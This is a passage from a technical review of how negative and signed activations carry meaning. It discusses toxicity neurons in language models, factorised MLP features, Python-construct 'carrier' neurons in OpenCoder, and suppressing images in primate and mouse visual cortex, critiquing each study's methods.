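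In another experiment, Yang and colleagues did not use the activations after DPO at all. They chose 55% of the neurons in each group and changed their activations by 1%, in the direction that both signs imply:

- towards toxicity, positive: multiply by 0.99
- towards toxicity, negative: multiply by 1.01
- away from toxicity, positive: multiply by 1.01
- away from toxicity, negative: multiply by 0.99

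The scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as with DPO or lower. A measure of how well the models reproduced Wikipedia sentences also fell, from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama, for example. The lower scores are the better evidence that small contributions from negatively active neurons add up, because the groups no longer depend on what DPO did. But all four groups were changed together. Ignoring the sign of the activation, and multiplying every neuron that points towards toxicity by 0.99 and all the others by 1.01, would show how much the sign matters. According to the example, this should increase toxicity through the negatively active neurons.

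### What depends on the probe

The groups have no threshold, so a neuron counts as pointing towards toxicity even if its cosine with the probe is only 0.001. In GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, cosines between random directions are typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so the label is weak evidence of what a neuron near that level means. Yang and colleagues also found that most of the neurons that reduced toxicity did not promote toxic words directly.

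In a test on GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the single probe with three perpendicular directions derived from the output vectors of 128 toxic neurons. The first promotes strong swearwords, the second mild insults and the third sexual terms. For 74.7% of neurons, the output vector pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. Vectors in random directions would do so 75% of the time, since all three signs would agree one time in four. So the typical neuron's alignment with toxicity looks like chance, and an equally reasonable probe could put it in a different group.

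The conclusion that the change spreads over many neurons depends less on the choice of probe, because patching a few hundred neurons had little effect on the toxicity scores. The probe also reads only the last layer, so multiplying an early neuron's output vector by the probe direction measures the neuron's direct contribution but not its effects through later layers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the measured reductions grow towards the end of the network.

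### Features made of signed neurons

Shafran and colleagues did not start from a known concept. They collected the activations of one MLP block in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looked for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, a list of weights that gives the activation of each neuron when that feature is present. Y gives the strength of every feature on every token. Ordinary nonnegative matrix factorisation requires all three matrices to be nonnegative, which would rule out negative activations. The semi-nonnegative version requires this only of Y, so A and Z can contain negative numbers. A feature can therefore combine neurons with positive and negative weights, but its strength on a token can't be negative.

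Here are two features that share the second of three neurons:

| Token contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A at strength 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B at strength 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 is positive for feature A and negative for feature B, and when both are present its activation is the same as when neither is. It would look uninvolved on such tokens, but the other two neurons still show that both features are present.

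Requiring strengths to be non-negative rules out some alternative descriptions of the same data. For example, two other features, half the sum of A and B and half their difference, would reproduce the table equally well, but B alone would then need a strength of −1 on the second feature. A drawback of this requirement is that two concepts that use the same neurons with exactly opposite signs need two features, as they do in a standard sparse autoencoder.

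Shafran and colleagues start from random matrices and update Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared difference between A and ZY. In each feature they keep only the 1% of weights with the largest magnitude (5% in GPT-2 Small), whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. That leaves about 143 neurons per feature in Llama 3.1 8B.

This method avoids the labelling problem of the toxicity groups. Reversing the sign of a gated neuron's activations also flips the signs of its weights in Z and its output vector, so the vector a feature adds to the residual stream stays the same. The scale of an activation is also partly a convention, and it still affects which neurons are among the top 1%.

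### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

For the main experiments, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 200 sentences about 20 concepts, then factorised the activations these produced in several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They tested the resulting features in two ways.

The first test measures whether a feature responds to its supposed concept. A language model described the feature from the tokens where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The score is the logarithm of the feature's average similarity to the activations on the fitting sentences divided by its average similarity to those on the others. More than three quarters of the features had a positive score, whereas we would expect about half to if the descriptions were irrelevant. Overall, the features did about as well as those of public autoencoders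 trained on the output of the MLP blocks. They did better than autoencoders of the same size trained on the 200 sentences, but these were a weak baseline because, with so little data, many of their features either responded to almost everything or never became active. Shafran and colleagues expect that more tuning would help.

In the second test, they amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the text was fluent and expressed the feature's concept. Here the factorised features beat both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a method that uses labelled examples, subtracting the average vector for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it.

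Shafran and colleagues tested every feature in both directions, because some suppress their concept instead of promoting it, and kept the best result across both directions and seven strengths. This is fair to all the methods, but the best results alone don't show how often the reversed feature worked better. The comparison therefore shows that signed combinations of neurons can influence the output, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of neurons with negative weights. One could measure that contribution by factorising again with all negative weights in Z set to zero and repeating the steering test.

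### Days of the week

Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences about units of time to look for neurons shared among the features for the seven days of the week. All seven features shared a core set of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days, and the working days also formed a group. Randomly chosen features overlapped little with any of them.

They then amplified parts of these features in GPT-2 Large and recorded how the scores of the seven day names changed. "Exclusive" neurons belong to only one day's feature.

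| Neurons amplified | Change for their own day | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, exclusive | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday, exclusive | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday, exclusive | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday, exclusive | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday, exclusive | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday, exclusive | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday, exclusive | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
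| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | – |

The core raises the score of every day name, and the exclusive neurons pick out one day, largely by lowering the scores of the others. One day's exclusive neurons lowered the score of another day's name in 40 of the 42 combinations. Tuesday's exclusive neurons barely raise the score of "Tuesday". The related concepts here share neurons that have the same effect on each of them, unlike the unrelated pairs on opposite sides of zero in the networks of Elhage and colleagues.

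These results provide little evidence about the negative end of a neuron's range. A neuron can lower the score of "Monday" through its output vector while its activation is positive, and GPT-2's ungated neurons have almost no negative range. The count of shared neurons also doesn't distinguish positive from negative weights. A neuron with large weights of opposite sign in two features would count as shared only if the threshold applied to magnitudes. Counting same-sign and opposite-sign sharing separately in a gated model would show whether unrelated features tend to lie at opposite ends of the same neurons.

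### What depends on the number of features

The number of features, k, determines how finely the method divides concepts. Shafran and colleagues factorised Z again, reducing k from 400 to 200, 100 and then 50. The features for single days merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days of the week. A smaller k forces some features to merge, so the useful finding is that related ones did. For a broader set of 873 sentences, they selected the published examples by hand, so it is unclear how often features merge this neatly.

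The settings also partly account for the finding that neurons belong to several features. If each feature keeps 1% of the neurons, the average neuron belongs to one feature when k is 100 and to four when k is 400. In GPT-2 Small, where each feature keeps 5%, the average at k = 400 is 20. Two unrelated features in that model would share about eight of their roughly 154 neurons by chance. The method therefore cannot measure the average number of concepts per neuron, but it can show that some features share far more neurons than chance would produce.

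There is also no clearly correct value of k, the number of features. Larger values usually improved the detection scores but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because that layer held fewer than k meaningful concepts. Shafran and colleagues tested no more than 400 features. They also did not systematically compare starting points, although the procedure begins with random matrices and can settle on different solutions. A neuron with a negative weight in one factorisation may therefore have no weight in the next. A feature is better evidence that the model itself combines those neurons if it recurs across several runs and values of k.

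## Measuring responses to Python constructs against ordinary behaviour

Repeated runs can also show how much measurements of single neurons depend on chance. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) generates the test prompts for each concept twice to check this. The method compares each neuron with its own ordinary behaviour, so a low value means that the activation is low for that neuron, not necessarily that it is below zero.

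The study, a preprint by a single author, examines OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The model has 24 layers with 6,144 gated neurons each, or 147,456 in total. The concepts are Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len". Because Python's grammar defines its constructs exactly, a program can check whether a text contains a loop.

### Three sets of prompts

Wilam measured how often names, nesting levels and neighbouring statements occur in 253,398 public Python files, then generated short prompts that match those frequencies. Each construct has its own sets A and B, and all constructs share set C.

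| Set | Content | Example for the "for" loop |
|---|---|---|
| A | The construct in its role | `for x in range(n):` |
| B | The construct's first token outside that role | "for" in a comment, in a string or as part of a name |
| C | Ordinary code with no chosen construct | Any Python code |

Subtracting a neuron's average activation on B from its average on A removes its response to the word "for" itself. For 18 constructs whose token has a second grammatical role, B also includes some prompts that use the token in that role. The second role of "for" is in comprehensions such as `[2*x for x in y]`, which build a list in a single expression. Wilam (2026) introduced the contrast between a construct and its token in *CSP-Atlas*, an earlier study of a smaller model.

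Sets A and B each have 720 prompts, built from eight basic forms of the construct. For example, one form of the loop counts through a range of numbers. Each form appears in 90 settings with different names, nesting and surrounding code.

All measurements use the activation at the construct's first token, here "for". OpenCoder processes text left to right, so this activation depends only on "for" and the text before it, not on the loop's variable or body. A large difference between A and B therefore shows that the neuron responds to something in the preceding text that distinguishes the start of a loop from other uses of the word.

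The neuron may be responding to something that is not specific to loops. Set A always places the token in code that Python executes, whereas most of set B places it in comments, strings or names. A neuron that only distinguished executable code from comments and strings could therefore show a large difference between the sets for every construct. None of Wilam's nine checks of the method tests for this.

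### Expressing a response in ordinary spreads

A difference of 0.5 between two averages is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 and negligible for one that varies by 10. Wilam therefore rescales each activation x by the neuron's behaviour on ordinary code:

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

entry = (average of z over A) − (average of z over B)

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on set C. Both depend on the kind of position. Wilam distinguishes 20 kinds, one for each combination of four token classes (keywords, names, symbols, and line breaks or indents) and five equal parts of the prompt. If all the measured tokens are in the same kind of position, μ₀ cancels and the entry is the difference between the two average activations, divided by σ₀. The 147,456 entries for a construct form its profile.

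The sign of an entry is not the sign of an activation. The examples below are for neurons with an ordinary spread of 0.5.

| Average activation in the role | Average activation outside the role | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +4 |
| 1 | 3 | −4 |
| −1 | −3 | +4 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 |

The second neuron has a negative entry because it responds less to the loop than to the word "for" elsewhere, although both activations are positive. The third neuron has negative activations but a positive entry. The fourth is the first with its signs reversed, so it responds more strongly to the loop than to the word elsewhere, but in the negative direction. A negative entry therefore means a lower activation in the role, which is a weaker response only if the activations are positive.

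Wilam's older method handled sign less well because it counted a unit as active if the magnitude of its value exceeded a threshold, such as 0.5. *CSP-Atlas* used this method, and *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) used it again to compare two larger code models. The units were entries of the MLP block's output vector instead of hidden neurons. A unit with a value of 0.8 on loops and −0.8 on the word "for" in comments would have counted as active on both, and so as responding to the word. With a spread of 0.4, the new method would give it an entry of +4.

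An entry measures the distance between two averages, so it can miss some responses. For example, a neuron that was high on loops over ranges and low on all other loops could have an entry near zero. The spread is also a poor summary for neurons whose values have a distribution with several peaks, such as the Wasserstein neurons of Sawmya and colleagues.

### Redrawn prompts and shuffled labels

Wilam generated sets A and B a second time, using the same eight forms but new names and surroundings. The cosine between the two resulting profiles shows how well they agree, and Wilam converts it to a distance:

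d = √[2 × (1 − cosine)]

The median cosine over 188 constructs was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17, used here as the noise unit. Two perpendicular profiles would be 1.41 apart, or about eight noise units. The unit measures only the effect of changing names and surroundings, because both versions share the same basic forms. To estimate the effect of choosing other forms, Wilam repeatedly resampled the eight forms and recalculated the results.

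The two versions also agreed in a network with random weights, where the median cosine was about 0.71, so close agreement alone does not show that the model has learned anything. This is because sets A and B differ systematically in their text, and random weights turn those differences into repeatable differences in activation. The trained model's profiles were much larger, with a typical length of 49 to 69 in one layer, compared with about 6 without training.

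To check whether a profile of this size could arise by chance, Wilam mixed the prompts of A and B, divided them at random into two new sets and calculated a profile from those. After 20 repetitions for each of 31 constructs, the real profile was typically 10.7 times as long as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, and always at least 7.2 times as long. Chance differences between prompts therefore cannot explain the profiles. But any systematic difference between A and B would also produce this result, including the difference between executable code and comments.

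### Whether the carrier set includes negative entries

Wilam defines a construct's carriers as the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, which is 7,373 neurons per construct. Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their members on average, but the carrier sets from the two versions of the prompts typically overlapped by about 84%. Roughly one carrier in six therefore depends on which names and surroundings were drawn.

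The published figures for the "for" loop imply that carriers' entries have a root-mean-square magnitude of about 2.1, compared with about 0.5 for the other neurons. This kind of average gives large entries more weight. A carrier is not necessarily selective for its construct, because the entry compares the loop only with other uses of "for", not with other constructs.

Wilam does not say whether "largest" means highest or furthest from zero. *Representational drift in a code model*, a companion paper on training, describes carriers as the neurons that "respond most" to a construct, which is also ambiguous. If only the highest entries count, the set leaves out every neuron whose value falls when the construct is in its role.

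Wilam reports that the largest 5% of entries account for about two thirds of the sum of the squared entries, for both keywords and built-in names. This calculation must rank entries by magnitude. A gated neuron's sign convention is arbitrary, so positive and negative entries should contribute about equally to the sum, and the highest 5% by signed value could account for no more than about half of it. The carrier set probably uses the same ranking, in which case about half of the carriers would have negative entries.

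Two constructs can then share a carrier that responds to both in the same way or in opposite ways, and the overlap between their carrier sets is the same in either case. This is the most important gap in the results for a study of negative responses, because the antipodal storage described by Elhage and colleagues would appear as a neuron that rises for one construct and falls for an unrelated one. The profiles include the signs, but Wilam released only the carrier sets of all constructs and a worked example for the "for" loop. Counting same-sign and opposite-sign sharing would require recording the model's activations again with the published prompts and code.

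### What constructs with shared carriers have in common

Wilam compared the carrier sets of 169 constructs and excluded the other 19 because the model's tokenizer did not consistently produce the same first token for each. The table gives overlaps at the end of the model's main training.

| Carrier sets compared | Share of carriers in common |
|---|---|
| The "for" loop, two versions of the prompts | 87% |
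| The "for" loop, indented and not indented | 49% |
| "If" as a statement and in a conditional expression | 27% |
| "For" as a loop and in a comprehension | 25–27% |
| A typical pair of constructs | 13% |
| Two random sets | 5% |

The second row compares two tokens in the same role. OpenCoder's vocabulary has separate entries for "for" with and without a space before it, and their initial vectors are almost perpendicular. The two versions of the loop still share about half of their carriers, while the same word in two roles shares about a quarter. Wilam concludes that neither the token nor the role alone determines the carriers.

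Wilam compares the 25% with the 5% expected by chance. The 13% for a typical pair of constructs is a fairer reference, because it includes whatever all constructs have in common. The loop and the comprehension share about twice that much. Their true similarity may be slightly greater, because the loop's set B contains some comprehensions, so the subtraction removes part of what the two have in common.

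Neurons that carry the loop occur in every layer. They are most common among neurons that carry many constructs, where their density is up to five times the 5% average. Part of this follows from the definition, since a neuron that belongs to most of the 169 sets is likely to belong to any particular one. Membership is very uneven. The average neuron belongs to about eight sets. If the sets were independent, only about one neuron in 6,000 would belong to none, but 11% belong to none and three neurons belong to all 169.

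These widely shared neurons could be responding to one broad property, such as whether the text is executable code, rather than being polysemantic in the usual sense. The choice of set B would then make that property part of every construct's profile. Comparing each construct with other constructs in executable code would show how much of the sharing remains.

Wilam grouped the constructs by how much their carriers overlapped. The groups largely matched kinds of names. All 69 exception classes, which represent errors such as `ValueError`, were grouped together, as were the 12 warning classes. The groups for built-in functions and types were more mixed. Four kinds of comprehension also formed a group. The grouping did not separate statements from expressions, and compound statements, which contain a block of other statements, did not form a group of their own.

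Wilam infers that whether constructs share carriers depends more on the kind of name than on the place in the grammar. However, 143 of the 169 constructs are built-in names and only 26 are elements of the grammar, so a grouping of all 169 has far more opportunity to separate kinds of names than kinds of statement. Exception names also tend to follow the same words, such as "raise" and "except". The measurement reflects only a token and the text before it, so similar contexts may account for some of the carriers that exception names share.

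*CSP-Atlas* reached a different conclusion. Its strongest group consisted of "import", "from … import", "break", "continue", "pass" and "assert". Their meanings have little in common, but each is a complete statement with no block beneath it. This study used a much smaller model, a different kind of unit and no correction for ordinary spread, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

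### Removing the carriers

Wilam then tested whether the model uses the carriers. For 16 constructs, the prompts contain positions where the grammar determines the next token, such as the colon that must end the first line of a loop. Wilam set a construct's carriers to zero and measured the loss at these positions, then did the same with random sets of 7,373 neurons. The loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

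In the fully trained model, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing a random set, which corresponds to a fall of about a third in the probability of the correct token. The rise was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs. For "try", which introduces code that may fail, the extra loss was 5.95 nats. The model normally gives the correct token there a probability of about 92%, and without the carriers this falls below 1%. The effect is much less certain for individual constructs, because only eight of the 16 carrier sets raised the loss more than every one of 320 random sets.

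Removing a random set of neurons is a lenient control, because the carriers include many neurons shared by dozens of constructs, and removing those might harm almost any prediction about code. Removing another construct's carriers would be a better control, because it would test whether the damage is specific to the construct.

The experiment also removes positive and negative responses together. Separating carriers by the sign of their entries would not help much, because that sign is arbitrary. A more useful test would be to find neurons whose entries have opposite signs for two constructs, reverse their responses to one construct, and check whether the model starts to treat that construct like the other.

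### How the carriers change during training

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) follows the same constructs from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training, using checkpoints that OpenCoder's developers released from many stages. The loss at positions where the grammar determines or narrows down the next token stopped improving after about 84 billion tokens, or 4% of the training. After that, it stayed flat in 20 of 24 measurement series and rose in the other four. The carriers of all 169 constructs kept changing until the end of training.

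For the constructs in the removal experiment, only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at 2 trillion. Removing the old carriers from the final model raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, but the 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old set could not be distinguished from a random one. The model also became more dependent on its current carriers during training. The extra loss from removing them rose from 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens to 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end.

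The replacement of carriers slowed but did not stop. Near the end, about 46% of a construct's carriers dropped out over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. Redrawing the prompts alone would account for about 16 percentage points of this. Wilam had predicted that most carrier sets would settle. To check that the analysis could have detected settling, Wilam inserted artificial examples into the data. The analysis detected 99% of the abrupt examples but missed gradual ones that began late in training.

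Neurons that left a set returned at a later checkpoint in 57% of 18 million departures, compared with 17% for other neurons that were outside the set at the same time. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with a changing subset doing so at any moment.

Neuroscientists call a similar change in animals representational drift, in which different neurons come to represent the same thing while behaviour stays the same. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (2024) cites studies of mice in which activity patterns in the hippocampus changed more the longer the animals were active in a place. It therefore treats drift as continued learning. A language model also keeps learning from other text after it has mastered a construct, but the OpenCoder data only weakly support continued learning as the cause of turnover. Frequent constructs did not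 have more stable carriers, and turnover was not higher in layers whose neurons came into use for other constructs more quickly.

Smaller sets of neurons may be more stable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B gradually moved from one attention head to another during training, and that by the end 18 neurons and a single head were enough for a working circuit. According to Wilam, the number of neurons in this circuit fell from 555 to a few dozen, which then largely persisted. The circuit study chose neurons by their effect on the answer, while Wilam's much larger sets are based on responses and so may include many neurons that contribute little. But narrowing Wilam's sets did not make them more stable, as the top 1% changed about as fast as the top 5%.

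If the ranking ignores sign, the turnover also leaves out changes of sign. A neuron whose entry went from +3 to −3 would still count as the same carrier, even though its response to a construct had reversed. The model's use of its neurons could therefore have changed more than the published figures show.

The drift affects how to interpret a neuron whose positive and negative activations correspond to different concepts. If most neurons that carry a construct can be replaced while the loss stays the same, the model probably does not depend on particular constructs sharing a neuron. An odd pairing would then be one of many pairings that would work, and a different checkpoint of the same model might not have it.

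### How much depends on the prompts and the baseline

The comparison between a construct and its token works only if sets A and B are otherwise alike, and they were not for eight compound statements, including the "for" loop. Wilam had intended the frequency of each type of neighbouring statement to differ by at most 15 percentage points between the sets, but the largest difference was 23 points for the "for" loop and 68 points for "if". Part of an entry for any of these eight statements may therefore be a response to its neighbours.

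Wilam could correct the imbalance for only two of the eight constructs by giving some prompts in set B more weight. For the "for" loop, the correction moved the profile about three times as far as redrawing the prompts did, but the carriers stayed almost the same. For "with", a statement that opens and closes resources such as files, the profile moved 5.5 times as far and the carriers changed noticeably.

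The choice of baseline affects which neurons count as carriers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 higher on loops than on other uses of "for", and its spread is 0.25 at keywords but 1 over all tokens. Its entry, the difference divided by the spread, is 2 with the keyword baseline and 0.5 with the all-token baseline, so it may be a carrier only with the keyword baseline. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position, the new carrier sets typically overlapped with the original ones by 73% to 87%. Removing the carriers chosen with a single baseline for all positions did more damage, 0.73 nats instead of 0.40. Wilam expected this because such a baseline favours neurons with large activations.

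The baseline also changes during training, which can make a response seem to grow when it has shrunk. From the first checkpoint to the last, the length of the "for" loop's profile fell from 184.5 to 96.0 when measured in raw activations but rose from 239.6 to 251.5 when measured in ordinary spreads. The neurons responded less to the loop, but their spread on ordinary code shrank even more. The same happened for most constructs, so Wilam uses raw activations to judge the size of a response and ordinary spreads only to rank neurons.

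Nobody has yet applied the full method to a second model. Wilam has only checked which constructs would be measurable in Pythia-1.4B, where 166 of the 188 passed. The older threshold method gives some idea of which findings might hold in other models. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B and measured what share of each construct's active units did not respond to its token alone. The models ranked 58 Python constructs similarly by this share, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the share peaked around layer 19 in the Qwen model and in layers 6 and 7 in the DeepSeek model, so the location of a construct's units in one model poorly predicts their location in another.

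## Suppressing images in visual cortex and image networks

Wilam compared each neuron in a code model with its own ordinary behaviour. Neuroscientists have to do something similar to study suppression in the brain, because a brain cell signals by sending electrical pulses (spikes) and cannot send fewer than none. An image can therefore suppress a cell only if the cell also fires without the image. A simple approximation is

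firing rate = max(0, baseline + drive)

where the baseline is the cell's rate while the animal looks at a plain grey screen, and the drive is the positive or negative effect of the image. The table shows two hypothetical cells, in spikes per second.

| Drive from the image | Cell with a baseline of 20 | Cell with a baseline of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +40 | 60 | 41 |
| −10 | 10 | 0 |
| −30 | 0 | 0 |

Only the cell with the higher baseline responds differently to the two suppressing images. It behaves like a ReLU neuron with a large positive bias.

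### Searching for suppressing images with a digital twin

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in macaques and mice as the animals viewed photographs. In macaques they studied V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4, a later area whose neurons respond to more complex shapes, textures and colours. In mice they studied V1 and two neighbouring areas, LM and LI. The monkeys saw each photograph for 120 milliseconds, which gave up to 20,000 responses per neuron.

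Even 20,000 photographs may not include the ones that suppress a cell most. Karantzas and colleagues therefore trained a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts each cell's response to an image. In the twin, all cells share an image network that turns the picture into a set of features. A separate part for each cell learns where in the picture to read these features and how to weight them. They kept only the cells for which the twin's predictions on unseen images correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded responses.

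| Species and area | Animals | Cells recorded | Cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 2 | 453 | 443 |
| Macaque V4 | 2 | 394 | 205 |
| Mouse V1 | 8 (all mouse areas) | 598 | 561 |
| Mouse LM | | 350 | 325 |
| Mouse LI | | 126 | 113 |

For the macaque cells, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and sorted them by predicted response. They also generated each cell's most and least exciting images by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to raise or lower the prediction. All images had the same overall contrast within the part of the picture the cells respond to, because otherwise the least exciting image might just be the faintest.

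They looked for suppressing images only in cells whose predicted responses had a skewness below 2. Cells above that threshold respond strongly to a few images and stay near a low baseline for the rest, so their responses can't fall much further. Skewness varies continuously from cell to cell, so the threshold is a practical choice.

### Checking the predictions on real cells

To check the twin, Karantzas and colleagues used 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4, all of which the monkeys had seen many times but which were not used in training. For each cell, they took the image with the lowest predicted response and checked where it ranked among the recorded responses. In cells with low skewness, it usually ranked near the bottom, and the firing rate was below baseline. In the other cells, its rank was close to random.

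This supports the predictions for moderately suppressing images, but the monkeys never saw the lowest of the 1.2 million images, which is a much more extreme case than the lowest of 150. A separately trained network identified the same images as extreme, so they are not specific to one network. However, both networks were trained on the same recordings and could make the same errors.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They trained networks on recordings from macaque V4, ran 500,000 photographs through them, and picked the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest predicted response for each cell. In a later session, they showed the monkey these images along with hundreds of random photographs. For the typical cell, the median response to the exciting images was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to the random ones, and the median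 response to the suppressing images was at the 5.5th.

The suppressing images also lowered firing below the rate during the grey screen that followed, so a lack of features alone doesn't explain their effect. Some cells fire briefly when an image disappears, which would raise the grey-screen rate, so the rate before an image is a safer baseline. Karantzas and colleagues used the 300 milliseconds before the first image as their baseline.

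In the published reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer argued that the twin's failure on about half of the V4 cells cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers replied that they had analysed only cells the twin predicted well. The objection therefore does not undermine the findings for those cells, but it is still unclear how common such responses are in V4 as a whole. In reply to another objection, the researchers conceded that images with equal overall contrast can differ in effective contrast for a cell that responds nonlinearly, so some suppression may still depend on contrast.

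### Distinct features instead of opposites

In textbook models of V1, the images that excite a cell least are either the inverse of its preferred pattern or have no pattern in common. Karantzas and colleagues simulated a "simple cell", which responds to a striped pattern in one exact position, and found that its least exciting images had the same stripes with light and dark exchanged. The least exciting images for a simulated "complex cell", which responds to the stripes in any position, were unrelated to one another.

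The recorded V1 cells fitted neither model. The images that excited them most contained edges or stripes of a particular orientation, as expected, but the images that excited them least differed from these in several properties at once, including orientation, fineness of detail and texture. In V4, the exciting images had features such as curved outlines, colour combinations and eye-like shapes. The suppressing images had equally recognisable features, such as a different arrangement of contours or a contrasting texture.

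To measure this, they used DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. The ten images that excited a cell least resembled one another more than they resembled random images, and by about as much as the ten that excited it most. The result was statistically significant for all 168 V4 cells tested. In V1, it was significant for the least exciting images in 281 of 315 cells and for the most exciting images in 293.

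In an online summary of the study, Franke and Karantzas describe what excites a neuron and what suppresses it as often qualitatively different rather than simple inverses. The study itself does not measure how the two are related. Gondur and colleagues found that a V4 cell's suppressing feature gives little information about its exciting one.

Gondur and colleagues also have indirect evidence that brains and image networks pair features differently. They predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of the values in ResNet-50, an image network with ReLU neurons. The values after the ReLU gave better predictions than the values before it, although the ReLU discards information. The researchers explain that each value before the ReLU pairs an exciting feature with a suppressing one, and V4 cells do not share these fixed pairings. After the ReLU, only the exciting features remain, and a weighted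 sum can pair them in any way. The predictions improved when the researchers added a layer that could recombine the values before applying a ReLU.

A cell's most and least exciting images both help predict how it responds to other images. Karantzas and colleagues placed about 200,000 images on a plane according to their DreamSim similarity to these two sets. In V4 cells with low skewness, position on this plane explained an average of 23% of the variation in the twin's predictions, compared with 4% when random images replaced both sets. Replacing only one set also made the fit worse. These cells therefore respond partly along a smooth scale between two features, but most of the variation depends on something else.

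### What suppresses one cell often excites another

Karantzas and colleagues then took the 15 most and 15 least exciting images for each cell and checked how they ranked for every other cell in the same area. Random images were equally likely to rank anywhere. A cell's most exciting images tended to rank high for other cells, but sometimes ranked very low. Its least exciting images ranked either very low or very high more often than in between. The pattern held between the two monkeys and also appeared in the mouse areas.

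They conclude that the cells in an area share a set of features, each of which excites some cells and suppresses others. This resembles the antipodal pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, except that here a feature appears in many cells and is paired with different features in different cells.

Some of the overlap could have a simpler explanation. The twin multiplies an image's features by weights for each cell, so an image with unusually strong features will tend to get extreme predictions for many cells, some high and some low, even if those cells have nothing in common. Matching the contrast of images does not ensure that their features are equally strong inside the network. The comparison between monkeys does not rule out this explanation, because the V4 predictions for both animals use the same fixed image network. Choosing random images with equally strong features would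 be a better control.

### Putting both ends into words

Images with high DreamSim similarity may not share anything a person could name. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbal descriptions capture what excites and suppresses cells in macaque V1 and V4, using digital twins of the same kind and 15 images from each end of each cell's response range.

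A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for every image. It then read the 15 captions from one end and summarised what they shared, for instance a prominent eye-like shape with strong contrast. It used this summary to write prompts for an image generator, and the twin predicted the cell's response to the new images. Because it is hard to specify exact position and size in words, Lad and colleagues also shifted, rotated and rescaled each new image to find its strongest effect. They did the same with random images as a control.

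The table gives the share of cells for which the best new image was among the most extreme 5% or 1% of natural images.

| Area and end | Cells | Extreme 5%, from description | Extreme 5%, random | Extreme 1%, from description | Extreme 1%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
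| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, descriptions of the images that suppress a neuron work as well as descriptions of the images that excite it. The V4 test is stricter than the one for Choi and colleagues' descriptions of language-model neurons, because new images have to produce the expected response, while the language-model descriptions only had to predict responses to existing examples.

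Descriptions of what suppresses a cell fail for more than 40% of the V1 cells. Lad and colleagues suggest that language is too coarse for properties such as exact orientation and fineness of detail. But excitation in V1 depends on the same properties, and descriptions of what excites a cell work for 96% of cells. Another possibility is that the generated pictures contain edges of many orientations, some of which excite the cell and cancel the suppression.

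The success rates may be inflated for two reasons. The new images were tested on the twin rather than on a monkey, so any error in how the twin models a cell would affect both the description and the test. Random images are also a lenient control, because images that produce extreme responses in one cell often do so in other cells too. A comparison with images generated from a different cell's description would show how much of the success depends on describing the right cell.

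### The objection from image networks

In networks with ReLU neurons, a list of the images that excite a neuron least may be uninformative. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) argues that a ReLU discards how negative a pre-activation is, so training does not push a neuron to be strongly negative on particular images.

They also found that the images that excite a neuron most and least often look unrelated. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, the least exciting images are roughly the most exciting ones with reversed colours, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, the pairing seems arbitrary. People could learn to predict the least exciting images from the most exciting ones in the first layer but not in later layers.

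Hamblin and colleagues propose studying images that excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time. They split the neuron's pre-activation into positive and negative contributions from the previous layer.

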